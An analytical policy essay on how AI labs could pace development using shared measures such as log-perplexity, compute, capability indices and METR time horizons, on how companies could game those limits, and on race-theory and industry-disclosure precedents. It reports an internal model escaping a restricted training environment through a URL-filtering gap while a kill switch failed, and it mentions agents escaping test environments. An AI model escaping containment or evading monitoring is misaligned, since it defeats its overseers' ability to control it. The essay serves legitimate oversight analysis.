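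Evenly spaced limits on loss would therefore be a mistake. If the minimum loss is 0.6, going from 0.80 to 0.75 removes a quarter of the remaining avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of it. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum. Later limits would have to be closer together, but nobody can say how close without knowing the minimum. If it were 0.69, no model could reach 0.68, so a limit there would have no effect.

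### Does a given loss predict a given danger?

Pachocki's case for limiting loss depends on a connection between a model's loss and what the model can do, which he found by looking back at models OpenAI had already built. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

thezvi accepts the history and questions the cause. Almost everything about OpenAI's models improved between 2022 and 2026, including their reinforcement learning and the time they spend thinking, so mathematical ability would rise as loss fell whether or not one produced the other. To separate them, one needs models whose loss and other qualities moved apart. GPT-4.5 and o3 are such a pair, and there the model with the higher loss was more capable.

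A second pair of models is less clear-cut. Anthropic had an internal model in August 2026 with a loss of 0.238 and an index score of 175.8. Opus 5.5, released the next month, had a worse loss (0.243) but a better score (177.4). The differences are small and could be noise, or the internal model may have had less later training.

Still, a limit on loss can guard against dangers for which nobody has written a test. The exact limit is partly arbitrary, but slowing down is reasonable when hazards can't be identified, as it is when driving in fog on an unfamiliar road. It is hard to persuade anyone that the risk of unknown dangers is greater at a loss of 0.70 than at 0.76.

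### Other yardsticks

Companies and governments have at least four alternatives.

| Measure | What it measures | Who can calculate it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Operations used to train a model | The developer exactly; outsiders roughly, from chips and power | Better methods get more from each operation |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General performance across many tests | Anyone who can run the model | Tests become too easy, and results depend on settings |
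| METR's time horizon | Length of task a model can complete | An evaluator with suitable tasks and access | Very wide error ranges for the best models |
| Research automation | How much AI speeds up AI research | Mostly people inside the company | No agreed definition, and secret evidence |

**Training computation** is the easiest measure to define. For a standard model, it is about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would use about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations.

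That is just under the 10^26 threshold above which California and New York treat a model as frontier AI. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, revealed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 also used less than 10^26, in many cases far less, including models that advanced the frontier. The estimate of about 10^27 for current frontier models, from a critic quoted by Hot Air, was therefore far too high for most of Anthropic's. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in any single run, because better methods now contribute more than larger runs. The company would still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

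Epoch AI points out that different kinds of training turn computation into capability at different rates, and that reasoning training can be especially productive. Adding up all of a model's operations ignores these differences. Since June, Anthropic has wanted the legal threshold for large developers lowered to 10^25 operations, which would cover more of its own models but still count all operations equally.

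**The Epoch Capabilities Index** comes closest to measuring what customers get. Epoch's statistical model assigns each AI model an ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and predicts a score of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, the predicted score is 50 percent if ability equals difficulty, 73 percent if ability is one unit higher, and 88 percent if it is two units higher. This method puts models that took different tests on the same scale, and harder tests can still separate models that score near the maximum on easier ones.

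But the equal steps on that scale come from the shape of the curve Epoch chose, so a 10-point rise may not mean the same increase in danger at 180 as at 130. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4, which is as wide as the 6.9-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's best unreleased model. Anthropic also ran Claude at its best internal settings but OpenAI's models at their public ones, so Claude's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra could easily come from the difference in settings.

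Trends in the best score across companies can also mislead, because different companies lead at different times. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast only in late 2025, perhaps because large-scale reasoning training arrived there later. If so, the industry as a whole did not speed up twice. A pacing agreement that tracked each company separately would avoid this mistake.

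**Time horizons** are easier to explain to a legislator. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, opens with an example in which Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish it in minutes.

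*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that early in 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but with a range from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so it failed too few to set a firm upper bound. Based on the estimates Lee lists for o1, GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, horizons had been doubling every three or four months. The top of the range is nearly four doublings above the bottom, so the range spans about a year of progress, too wide for a limit meant to give six months' warning.

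Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are still getting harder to measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that neat tasks with checkable answers exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Both could be right, since METR may not know how good the best models are at its tasks, and those tasks may also be easier than real jobs.

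**Research automation** is closest to what the July signatories fear, and the least settled. One of METR's attempts to measure it is the "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR compares what people and AI agents have to spend for the same improvement, and the horizon is the budget beyond which people become cheaper than AI agents.

METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent had cost about $2,500 of human work. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the highly tuned record. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Measuring everything in dollars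 is sensible, but stronger models have appeared since, and one small contest is very different from a company's research program.

METR also tried to estimate the effect inside a company. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the result as roughly a doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

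These measures can disagree even about whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI compared four of them and found an acceleration in three. The fourth used a set of machine learning problems on which models had only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies had not been training them for those conditions. Negotiators who chose that measure would have found no acceleration.

### When a score becomes a limit

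AI companies normally want high scores. OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and outsiders have learned to watch for exaggeration. Under a limit, a company near it would instead want its model to look slightly weaker than it is, and most of the habits outsiders use to catch inflated scores would not help them detect understated ones.

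The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a developer can easily raise a model's measured loss without hurting the finished product. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, toward the end of pretraining, which brings the loss down. A developer could change that schedule and make up the difference later. It could also train partly toward some goal other than predicting the next token, or leave the test text in a format unfamiliar to the model. A model that would have scored 0.695 needs a measured loss only about 0.7 percent higher to stay outside a limit of 0.70. A developer may have respectable technical reasons for each of these choices, so none of them has to be fraud.

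Kaplan thinks general tests of finished models are safer because customers pay for the abilities the tests measure. A company that wanted a lower index score would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors catch lies more easily than odd training choices. This is right for models on sale, but a company can test an unreleased model with less thinking time or without tools, and no customer will notice. His preferred measure is therefore weakest for unreleased models, where pacing needs it most, unless someone outside the company chooses the test settings.

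A limit on computation would encourage companies to split it between models. Under a limit of 10^26 operations, a company could use 9 × 10^25 on one model, have that model write training text for a successor, and use another 9 × 10^25 on the successor. Regulators could count both, but they would then have to decide how many earlier models to include, and almost every model now is built with help from earlier ones.

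The error ranges for time horizons are wide enough to cause disputes. If the limit were 24 hours, the developer of a model like Opus 4.6 would cite the central estimate of 12 hours, and a worried regulator would cite the top of the range, 66 hours. It would be better to apply the limit to the top of the range. A company would then gain from helping evaluators build harder tasks, since better tests would narrow the range and might show that its model is under the limit. If the limit applied to the central estimate, imprecise tests would not hurt the company.

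Research automation may be the easiest to disguise. A company could get around a limit on work that AI does without people by having someone approve each step without reading it. It could get around a limit on AI's share of research spending by moving some of the costs to another department.

A mismatch between measures is a more informative sign of possible manipulation than results clustered just inside a threshold. Investigators often look for such clusters, but companies that honestly stopped at the limit would produce them too. If a model's loss stayed at 0.701 while its general capability kept rising, either the company had improved its later training, which the rules might allow, or it was hiding a better base model. An auditor with the training records could find out which.

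### A minimum specification

No single measure is good enough to base a limit on. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. Pachocki's "perplexity and other measurements" could include all of these, so the two companies' positions are closer than they appear in their essays. To use loss as one of the measures, companies would have to settle at least five things.

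1. The test text should come from a body that doesn't build models, which would keep it secret. It should mix code with scientific and ordinary writing in several languages, all newer than the training data of any model that takes the test. The body would have to replace the text regularly, and run the old and new versions side by side at each change so that the series didn't break.
2. Companies should report bits per byte, along with the loss per token and the average token length, so that others can check the arithmetic.
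3. They should measure the base model once its learning rate has come all the way down, before reinforcement learning starts. A company that mixes the two stages should report the lowest loss at any point. A capability score for the finished model, at settings that an outsider chooses, should follow.
4. Reports should come at fixed intervals during training, perhaps monthly, and again before a company first uses a model for its own research.
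5. Every frontier model should count, whether or not the company ever sells it. In August Anthropic already had an internal model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which it had not yet released, so figures for released models alone would have been out of date.

The first two would take little work, because OpenAI and Anthropic already calculate loss routinely and converting it requires only a count of bytes. The test text is more awkward, because a developer must either give its unreleased model to the people who keep the text, or receive the text and be trusted to delete it.

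## Does publishing the numbers slow companies or speed them up?

A loss report that every company trusted could still speed up the race. A developer's managers who see a flat curve may conclude that their closest rival is holding back and that they can slow down too. If they see that the rival is a model generation ahead, they are more likely to move people from safety testing to training. One report can have both effects because the slope of the curve shows how a rival is behaving and the height shows how good its model is.

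In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Lawfare says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Each lab may also have kept going because it thought itself more careful than the rest. Publishing shared numbers could make labs more confident that others would follow, but it probably wouldn't change a lab's belief that it is more careful than the others.

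OpenAI says it published its figures despite their "competitive sensitivity". Rivals could see from them that pretraining was producing gains again after years of little progress, which gave a company that had put most of its money into reinforcement learning a reason to move some of it back to pretraining.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which information can make everybody less safe. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success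 at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

If everyone's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up in capability and enmity is 1, meaning the runner-up thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by dropping its own to just under 0.2. That would give the runner-up nearly a 20 percent chance of success, while losing would give it nothing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3.

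Lower enmity makes the leader safer. If enmity (e) is 0.5, the runner-up gets half the value of a rival's success, and the leader can keep its safety at 0.6. The runner-up could win with a safety level of 0.3, but it would gain nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is worth the same amount (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

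When capabilities are secret, each team has to guess how close the others are. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Range of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

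A larger µ means that capability matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, but AI companies can test their own models. Publication therefore takes them from knowing only their own capabilities to knowing everyone's. This raises the risk in the two cases where µ is 2, and lowers it only where capability matters less and the teams are milder rivals.

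The number of teams can matter far more than what they know. With five teams, a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1, the risk is about 67 percent whether or not they publish.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when both µ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. But they add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements. This exception matters here because OpenAI published its figures in the hope of an agreement.

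The model also leaves out a lot. Its teams choose once, cannot punish each other and have no agreement to keep. It assumes a disaster is equally bad for all of them, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. It also assumes the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) replaced that certainty with a chance of winning that depends on how decisive the race is. In a decisive race, a small lead nearly guarantees victory. In a common formula, a competitor with a lead of d wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness. If the lead is 0.1, the chance is 55 percent when m is 2, 73 percent when m is 10, and over 99 percent when m is 50. The 2013 model corresponds to an infinite m.

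Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects in the newer model. Competitors may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and cut corners to get ahead. A 2022 draft of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reports that publishing is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is very decisive. In a less decisive race, a competitor that knows it is well ahead or well behind gains little by cutting corners, so it spends more on safety. A competitor that doesn't know where it stands keeps taking risks in case the race is close.

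*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, similarly finds that a laggard with little capability leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. So it may be safe to tell a company that it is too far behind to catch up.

The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The more the losers' precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because losers tend to be competitors who were behind and took fewer precautions. Every competitor is also tempted to rely on the others' precautions, and publishing capabilities would not remove that temptation.

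The race for the atomic bomb gives some support to both sides. The draft attributes the American preference for speed over safety partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress, which better information would have reduced. But the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

In these models, companies that learn they are nearly level are the most likely to cut corners, which makes what OpenAI and Anthropic have published rather worrying. The two companies' best released AI models are three points apart on Anthropic's capability index, and their losses have fallen by similar percentages since 2024.

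It is much harder to judge how decisive the race between AI companies is. If a short lead becomes enough to win permanently, figures that were harmless to publish in 2026 could become dangerous to publish.

However, both models are about knowing a rival's *capability*, while pacing depends on knowing its *behavior*. In an assurance game, restraint makes sense when a company has evidence that its rival is keeping to a limit. An outside body could publish only that evidence, by reporting whether each company was within the limit but not by how much. This would reassure companies without ranking them, but they wouldn't see the trend that would warn them a rival was about to reach the limit.

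### Chip makers and chemical plants

Industries have published figures about themselves for decades, with very different results. In the early 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, began to publish a roadmap of what each future generation of chips would need and when. Other countries' industries joined in the late 1990s, and the last edition came out in 2016. The roadmap gave suppliers shared targets, because a chip maker cannot move to smaller features until many suppliers have the right lenses, chemicals and machines. It was not meant to slow anything down.

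The 1994 edition expected a new generation every three years. Intel, then the leading manufacturer, did it in about two.

| Smallest feature in the 1994 roadmap | Target year | Year Intel began production | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 micrometers | 1998 | 1997 | 1 |
| 0.18 | 2001 | 1999 | 2 |
| 0.13 | 2004 | 2001 | 3 |
| 0.10 (Intel's version was 0.09) | 2007 | 2003 | 4 |
| 0.07 (Intel's version was 0.065) | 2010 | 2005 | 5 |

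Later editions of the roadmap set earlier dates, and companies tried to beat those too. Each manufacturer knew from the published dates when to expect its rivals to have the same equipment, so it could gain an advantage only by getting it sooner. The economist Kenneth Flamm gives some of the credit for the shorter interval to the roadmap and to Sematech, the industry's research consortium.

It is hard to say how much credit the common targets deserve. Intel and AMD were competing for a booming personal computer market and would have hurried anyway. Common targets also could not keep the pace up once the engineering became hard enough. Intel took about five years, from 2014 to 2019, to get from its 14-nanometer generation to volume production of the next.

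Still, companies could easily treat a series of AI thresholds as a roadmap. Pachocki meant his forecast of new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 partly as a reason for caution, but a competitor's research director could treat that range as a target in order to gain those abilities.

The US Toxics Release Inventory is the more encouraging case. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law required manufacturers to report how much of about 300 chemicals each plant released, but it set no limit on releases. The Environmental Protection Agency published the first figures in June 1989.

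Some companies acted before the figures were published. In 1988 Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90 percent by the end of 1992. On the first day the figures were public, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value, James Hamilton found. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their releases more than others in their industries.

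Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by about 45 percent between 1988 and 1999. Researchers cannot say exactly how much of the drop was caused by disclosure, because nobody collected figures for each plant before reporting began. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and manufacturers were phasing out solvents that damage the ozone layer. Lori Bennear found that state laws requiring plants to plan how to reduce pollution cut releases at those plants by nearly 30 percent.

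The reports also overstated the decline. Bennear estimated that up to 40 percent of the decline in Massachusetts may have come from plants that dropped below the reporting threshold and disappeared from the data. If that were true of the whole country, the 45 percent decline would shrink to about 27 percent, before allowing for the effects of any other law. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from air monitors and found that lead and nitric acid in the air had not fallen as much as the reports implied. Disclosure probably reduced pollution, but by much less than 45 percent.

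The two industries responded differently because the people reading their figures wanted different things. A plant's neighbors, local reporters and nervous investors all wanted releases to fall, so the inventory's figures embarrassed companies, and polluting more won them hardly any customers. A chip maker's customers wanted smaller and faster chips, so a manufacturer that got ahead of the roadmap could advertise its lead.

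Until companies agree on a limit, publishing log-perplexity is mostly advertising for the company that is ahead. A lower figure means a better model, and most of the customers, investors and job applicants who see it want the next one to be lower. An agreed limit could make a low figure embarrassing. If companies had promised to stop at 0.70, a report of 0.69 would be evidence of a broken promise as well as good engineering.

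Some figures would embarrass an AI company even if no limit were set on them, such as the number of times its agents escaped from a test environment or how long it took anyone to notice. Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google publish risk reports, which thezvi values because they often reveal facts that are embarrassing for the labs, alarming, or both. A pacing scheme that borrowed from the inventory would publish figures like these beside each capability score. It would also have to avoid the Massachusetts problem, perhaps by requiring any company that has reported once to keep reporting.

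### AI scores as advertising

METR, the group behind the time-horizon chart, set out to inform the public and policymakers about the pace of AI. According to The Indian Express, Wall Street investors now study the chart too, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in the hope of keeping its line rising. METR's staff told the paper that they favor no particular outcome, but OpenAI and Anthropic have still competed for the top position.

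The record for the longest estimate changes hands quickly. According to Lee, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took it in February 2026 with an estimate twice as long as that for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. The chart's wide error ranges make it a poor basis for judging which company is ahead, but companies can still use it in announcements.

It is less clear that the chart made AI progress faster. Customers pay for agents that can do long programming tasks, so companies would have built them even if METR had never published anything. The chart may have had more effect on investors, who needed a simple picture of where their money was going. If so, it sped up progress mainly by making computing power easier to finance.

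Microsoft gave a clearer example with prediction error. On 15 October 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, told employees that the company now had "a stronger pre-trained base model" than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it had used a quarter of the computing power. According to Mint, which took the remarks from Business Insider, the comparison came from internal tests of how well models understand and predict patterns, and relied on technical information Microsoft had about OpenAI's models.

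Microsoft was more modest in public. That day it announced that it had pretrained MAI-Base-2, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 16,000 Nvidia processors over 38 days. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) notes that the published comparison covered only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and did not show that Microsoft had beaten OpenAI.

Suleyman spoke five weeks before OpenAI published its series, so publication cannot have started this rivalry. But it could make the rivalry much more visible. Microsoft was able to compare itself with OpenAI because the two are partners. A common measure would let every company compare itself with its rivals, and whichever came out ahead could announce the result publicly instead of only at a staff meeting.

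A leader's example can also make rivals both more careful and faster. Amodei's case for Anthropic is that it can start a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. In his November essay, he admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A published capability score strengthens both effects, because it shows competitors that a careful company can lead and how far behind they are.

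### What made OpenAI and Anthropic slow down

Both companies did slow parts of their work in 2026, and gave reasons for doing so.

| What slowed | When it became public | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | August | The Hugging Face hack, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking |
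| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | Safety and security work after another model escaped |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | October, and in more detail on 30 November | Better protection for the model and better alignment |
| Anthropic began to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 30 November | To keep AI from speeding up its own development too quickly |

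The August pause comes closest to what supporters of pacing signals have in mind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that on 7 August OpenAI decided Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then extended its strictest monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. The company expects staff to pause whatever set off a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

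So a threshold can slow a company down. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring also added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the activity it covered. But OpenAI had written this threshold for itself, to address one specific danger, and no rival had to stop when Astra approached it. Altman called for common standards at the same time, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the pause.

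An accident caused OpenAI's September pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment by finding a gap in the filtering of internet addresses, and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. A company in that position doesn't need published numbers to know it should stop.

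Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted Anthropic's training delay. He said the company used the time to move people to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. The company will delay further if it isn't satisfied by January.

The delay added very little time to prepare for dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued its research, so its engineers could keep improving the methods they would use in January.

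In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it while AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A short wait can have more effect than a longer delay because it applies again to each new frontier model. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, and Global News attributes the gap between what he recommends and what his company has adopted to pressure from investors and competitors.

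The purpose of pacing is to let safety work keep up, so days of delay are an incomplete measure of success. Fixing 18,000 security problems could be worth six weeks even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. But outsiders cannot easily judge this, because Anthropic has not said how many of the problems were serious or how many it would have fixed anyway.

Outsiders could not see the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but careful column in Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, with Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. The writer still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of "more than a month" to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October. The 14-day wait is even harder to check,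 because safety work is exempt, Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and it has not promised to publish a record of who used the model for what.

A published loss curve would help outsiders detect a pause only if it had enough points. At OpenAI's recent rate of improvement, six weeks of progress lowers log-perplexity by about 0.018. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased November model is 0.029. If a company reports a new model every few months, outsiders couldn't distinguish a six-week delay from normal variation in its schedule. Monthly reports during training might show the delay, but outsiders would still have to trust the company's statement that it was deliberate.

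Investors did not seem to mind Amodei's essay. Anthropic's shares rose on the day he published it, even though the company's prospectus had warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But a major index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the essay may have had nothing to do with the rise. If companies can announce modest delays without losing value, they have less reason to hide them, though investors' reaction to a long delay is still untested.

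None of these slowdowns can be traced to a shared metric. OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's training delay were public before OpenAI published its loss figures on 22 November. The 14-day wait came eight days later, but Amodei presents it as a first step toward his proposed law and does not connect it to any company's loss figures. The timing is weak evidence against shared measurement, because two weeks gave companies little time to change their training plans and there was no agreed limit to respond to.

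Measurements inside a company may have mattered more than published ones. In September Amodei gave two reasons for becoming convinced that companies must slow down, and the first was the drastic speed-up in AI since the summer. Altman also said the August pause came because progress had accelerated significantly. Both men run companies that could watch their own unreleased models improve, and both concluded that safety work was falling behind. Their rivals saw much less of this evidence at the time. Since OpenAI published its figures, rivals have published some of their own, Microsoft almost at once and Anthropic on 4 December.

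## When voluntary disclosure becomes a common standard

Microsoft and Anthropic followed OpenAI's example even though nobody could make them. Economists have an old explanation for this kind of imitation, and they have identified many reasons why it often stops before it reaches a whole industry.

### Why silence looks like bad news

The economist Sanford Grossman published one version of the explanation in 1981. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result with a salesman who may hide facts about a product but cannot lie about them. If disclosure costs the salesman nothing and the buyer can tell when he has left something out, the buyer should assume that the missing information is very bad. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

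Suppose many sellers have products whose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If nobody publishes a score, every product sells for 50. Every seller above 50 then gains by publishing, and one at 90, for example, can get 90. Buyers then know that the remaining products lie between 0 and 50, so they pay 25 for them, which gives sellers between 25 and 50 a reason to publish. The price of an undisclosed product halves with each round, and after seven rounds only sellers below 1 still haven't published. Economists call this unraveling. As Harbaugh and To (2005) put it, sellers have to disclose even mediocre or bad news so that buyers don't suspect something worse.

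Real sellers often stay silent. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result and calls many of them strong. Changing the assumptions one at a time in the example shows how much each matters.

Suppose first that publishing a score costs 10. If every seller below some quality t stays silent, their products sell for t/2, the average quality of that group. A seller at exactly t earns the same whether it publishes or not, so t − 10 = t/2, and t is 20. A fifth of sellers therefore stay silent. If publishing costs 25, half of them do, and at 50 nobody publishes. For an AI company, the loss from publishing comes mostly from what its rivals learn from the score.

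Sellers can also stay silent when they have a believable excuse. If one seller in five has no score and cannot prove it, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller lacks a score or is hiding one. A silent product then sells for about 31, and every seller with a score below 31 stays silent. Inattentive buyers also make it easier to hide low scores. If a quarter of buyers assume that a silent product is average, sellers with scores below 20 stay silent. Dranove and Jin suspect that hospital patients behave similarly and may keep believing that their own hospital is above average, whatever it declines to publish.

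If nobody can check the claims, the process fails. A seller at 10 can claim 100 as easily as anyone else, so buyers ignore all the scores and go back to paying 50.

The hardest case for AI is when readers of the figure want different things, since a low loss attracts investors but may worry regulators. Let quality now mean capability, and suppose a regulator can act only on a published figure and imposes costs of 60 on any company that reports more than 80. A company at 100 would then get 40 by publishing. If the companies above 80 keep quiet, investors know that the silent group includes both the strongest and the weakest, so they value it at (20 × 90 + t × t/2) ÷ (20 + t), where t is again the point below which weak companies hide. Setting this equal to t gives about 43. Every company above 80 or below 43 therefore does better by staying silent, and only those in between report.

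A limit on log-perplexity could discourage disclosure if publication were the only way to catch a company that had passed the limit. The leading companies have been the most willing to publish so far, but they would have the strongest reason to stop once a limit was in force.

Competition can also discourage companies from disclosing. Hotz and Xiao study markets where customers differ in what they want, and Dranove and Jin explain that better information in such markets can set off a price war that hurts good and bad sellers alike. Sometimes disclosure would damage every company that published its figures. All cigarette makers, even those with less harmful brands, were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking because the subject put people off cigarettes altogether. An AI company whose agents escape less often than its rivals' might be similarly reluctant to have companies publicly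 ranked by escapes.

### Four conditions

Unraveling only gets companies to publish their figures. The figures become a common standard only if the companies also measure in the same way, and that standard restrains them only if a bad figure has consequences. That gives four conditions.

1. Outsiders can check a figure, and can tell when a company has one and is withholding it.
2. The people a company depends on want the figure to move in the same direction, and care enough to outweigh the cost of publishing.
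3. Someone other than the individual company decides how to measure.
4. Someone can punish a company for leaving the scheme or for doing badly in it.

Three industries have tried to create common standards with different conditions in place.

| Condition | Voluntary carbon reporting | Responsible Care before 2002 | US nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can check | Sometimes | No, members graded themselves | Yes, by inspection |
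| Readers want the same thing | Mostly | Yes, but could not tell members apart | Yes |
| Common method | From 2001, with many options | Common practices, no common targets | Yes |
| Punishment | No | Expulsion, never used | Insurers and a regulator |

### Carbon accounts

In the 1990s the US Department of Energy opened a voluntary registry of greenhouse gas reductions. Companies decided what to report, so a company could describe one successful project and leave out the rest of its business. Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon later compared electricity companies' reports with their actual emissions. As a group, the companies in the registry reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas emissions from companies outside it fell.

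In 2001, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development published the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a common method for measuring companies' emissions. It divides a company's emissions into those from its own operations (scope 1), those from the energy it buys (scope 2) and those from its suppliers and customers (scope 3). CDP, a nonprofit backed by large investors, sent companies questionnaires based on the protocol and made non-responses easy to see by grading them F. More than 23,000 companies reported through CDP in 2023, up from a few hundred two decades earlier.

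Many companies followed the leaders but kept a lot of freedom over what to include. Lena Klaaßen and Christian Stoll examined 56 technology companies and found that their reports left out about half of their total emissions, mostly in scope 3. In 2017, a task force set up by financial regulators recommended 11 climate disclosures. Five years later, 58 percent of the large companies the task force reviewed made at least five of them, and 4 percent made all 11.

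It took 22 years to get from the 2001 protocol's shared method to a standard that governments could enforce. In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board, part of the foundation behind most of the world's accounting rules, issued a global standard for climate disclosure. It requires companies to report emissions in all three scopes, normally by the protocol's method. The standard binds a company only where a government adopts it, and by mid-2025, 36 jurisdictions had done so or were in the process of doing so.

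Figures for scopes 1 and 2 are now fairly comparable, while those for scope 3 still depend heavily on estimates. Reporting has had a smaller effect on emissions, mainly where it is compulsory. When Britain made listed companies report, their emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to those of similar European companies. Sorabh Tomar found a drop of almost the same size at American industrial sites that had to report from 2010, probably because managers could see for the first time how they compared with their peers. But another study of the American rules found that electricity companies had moved some of their emissions to plants too small to have to report.

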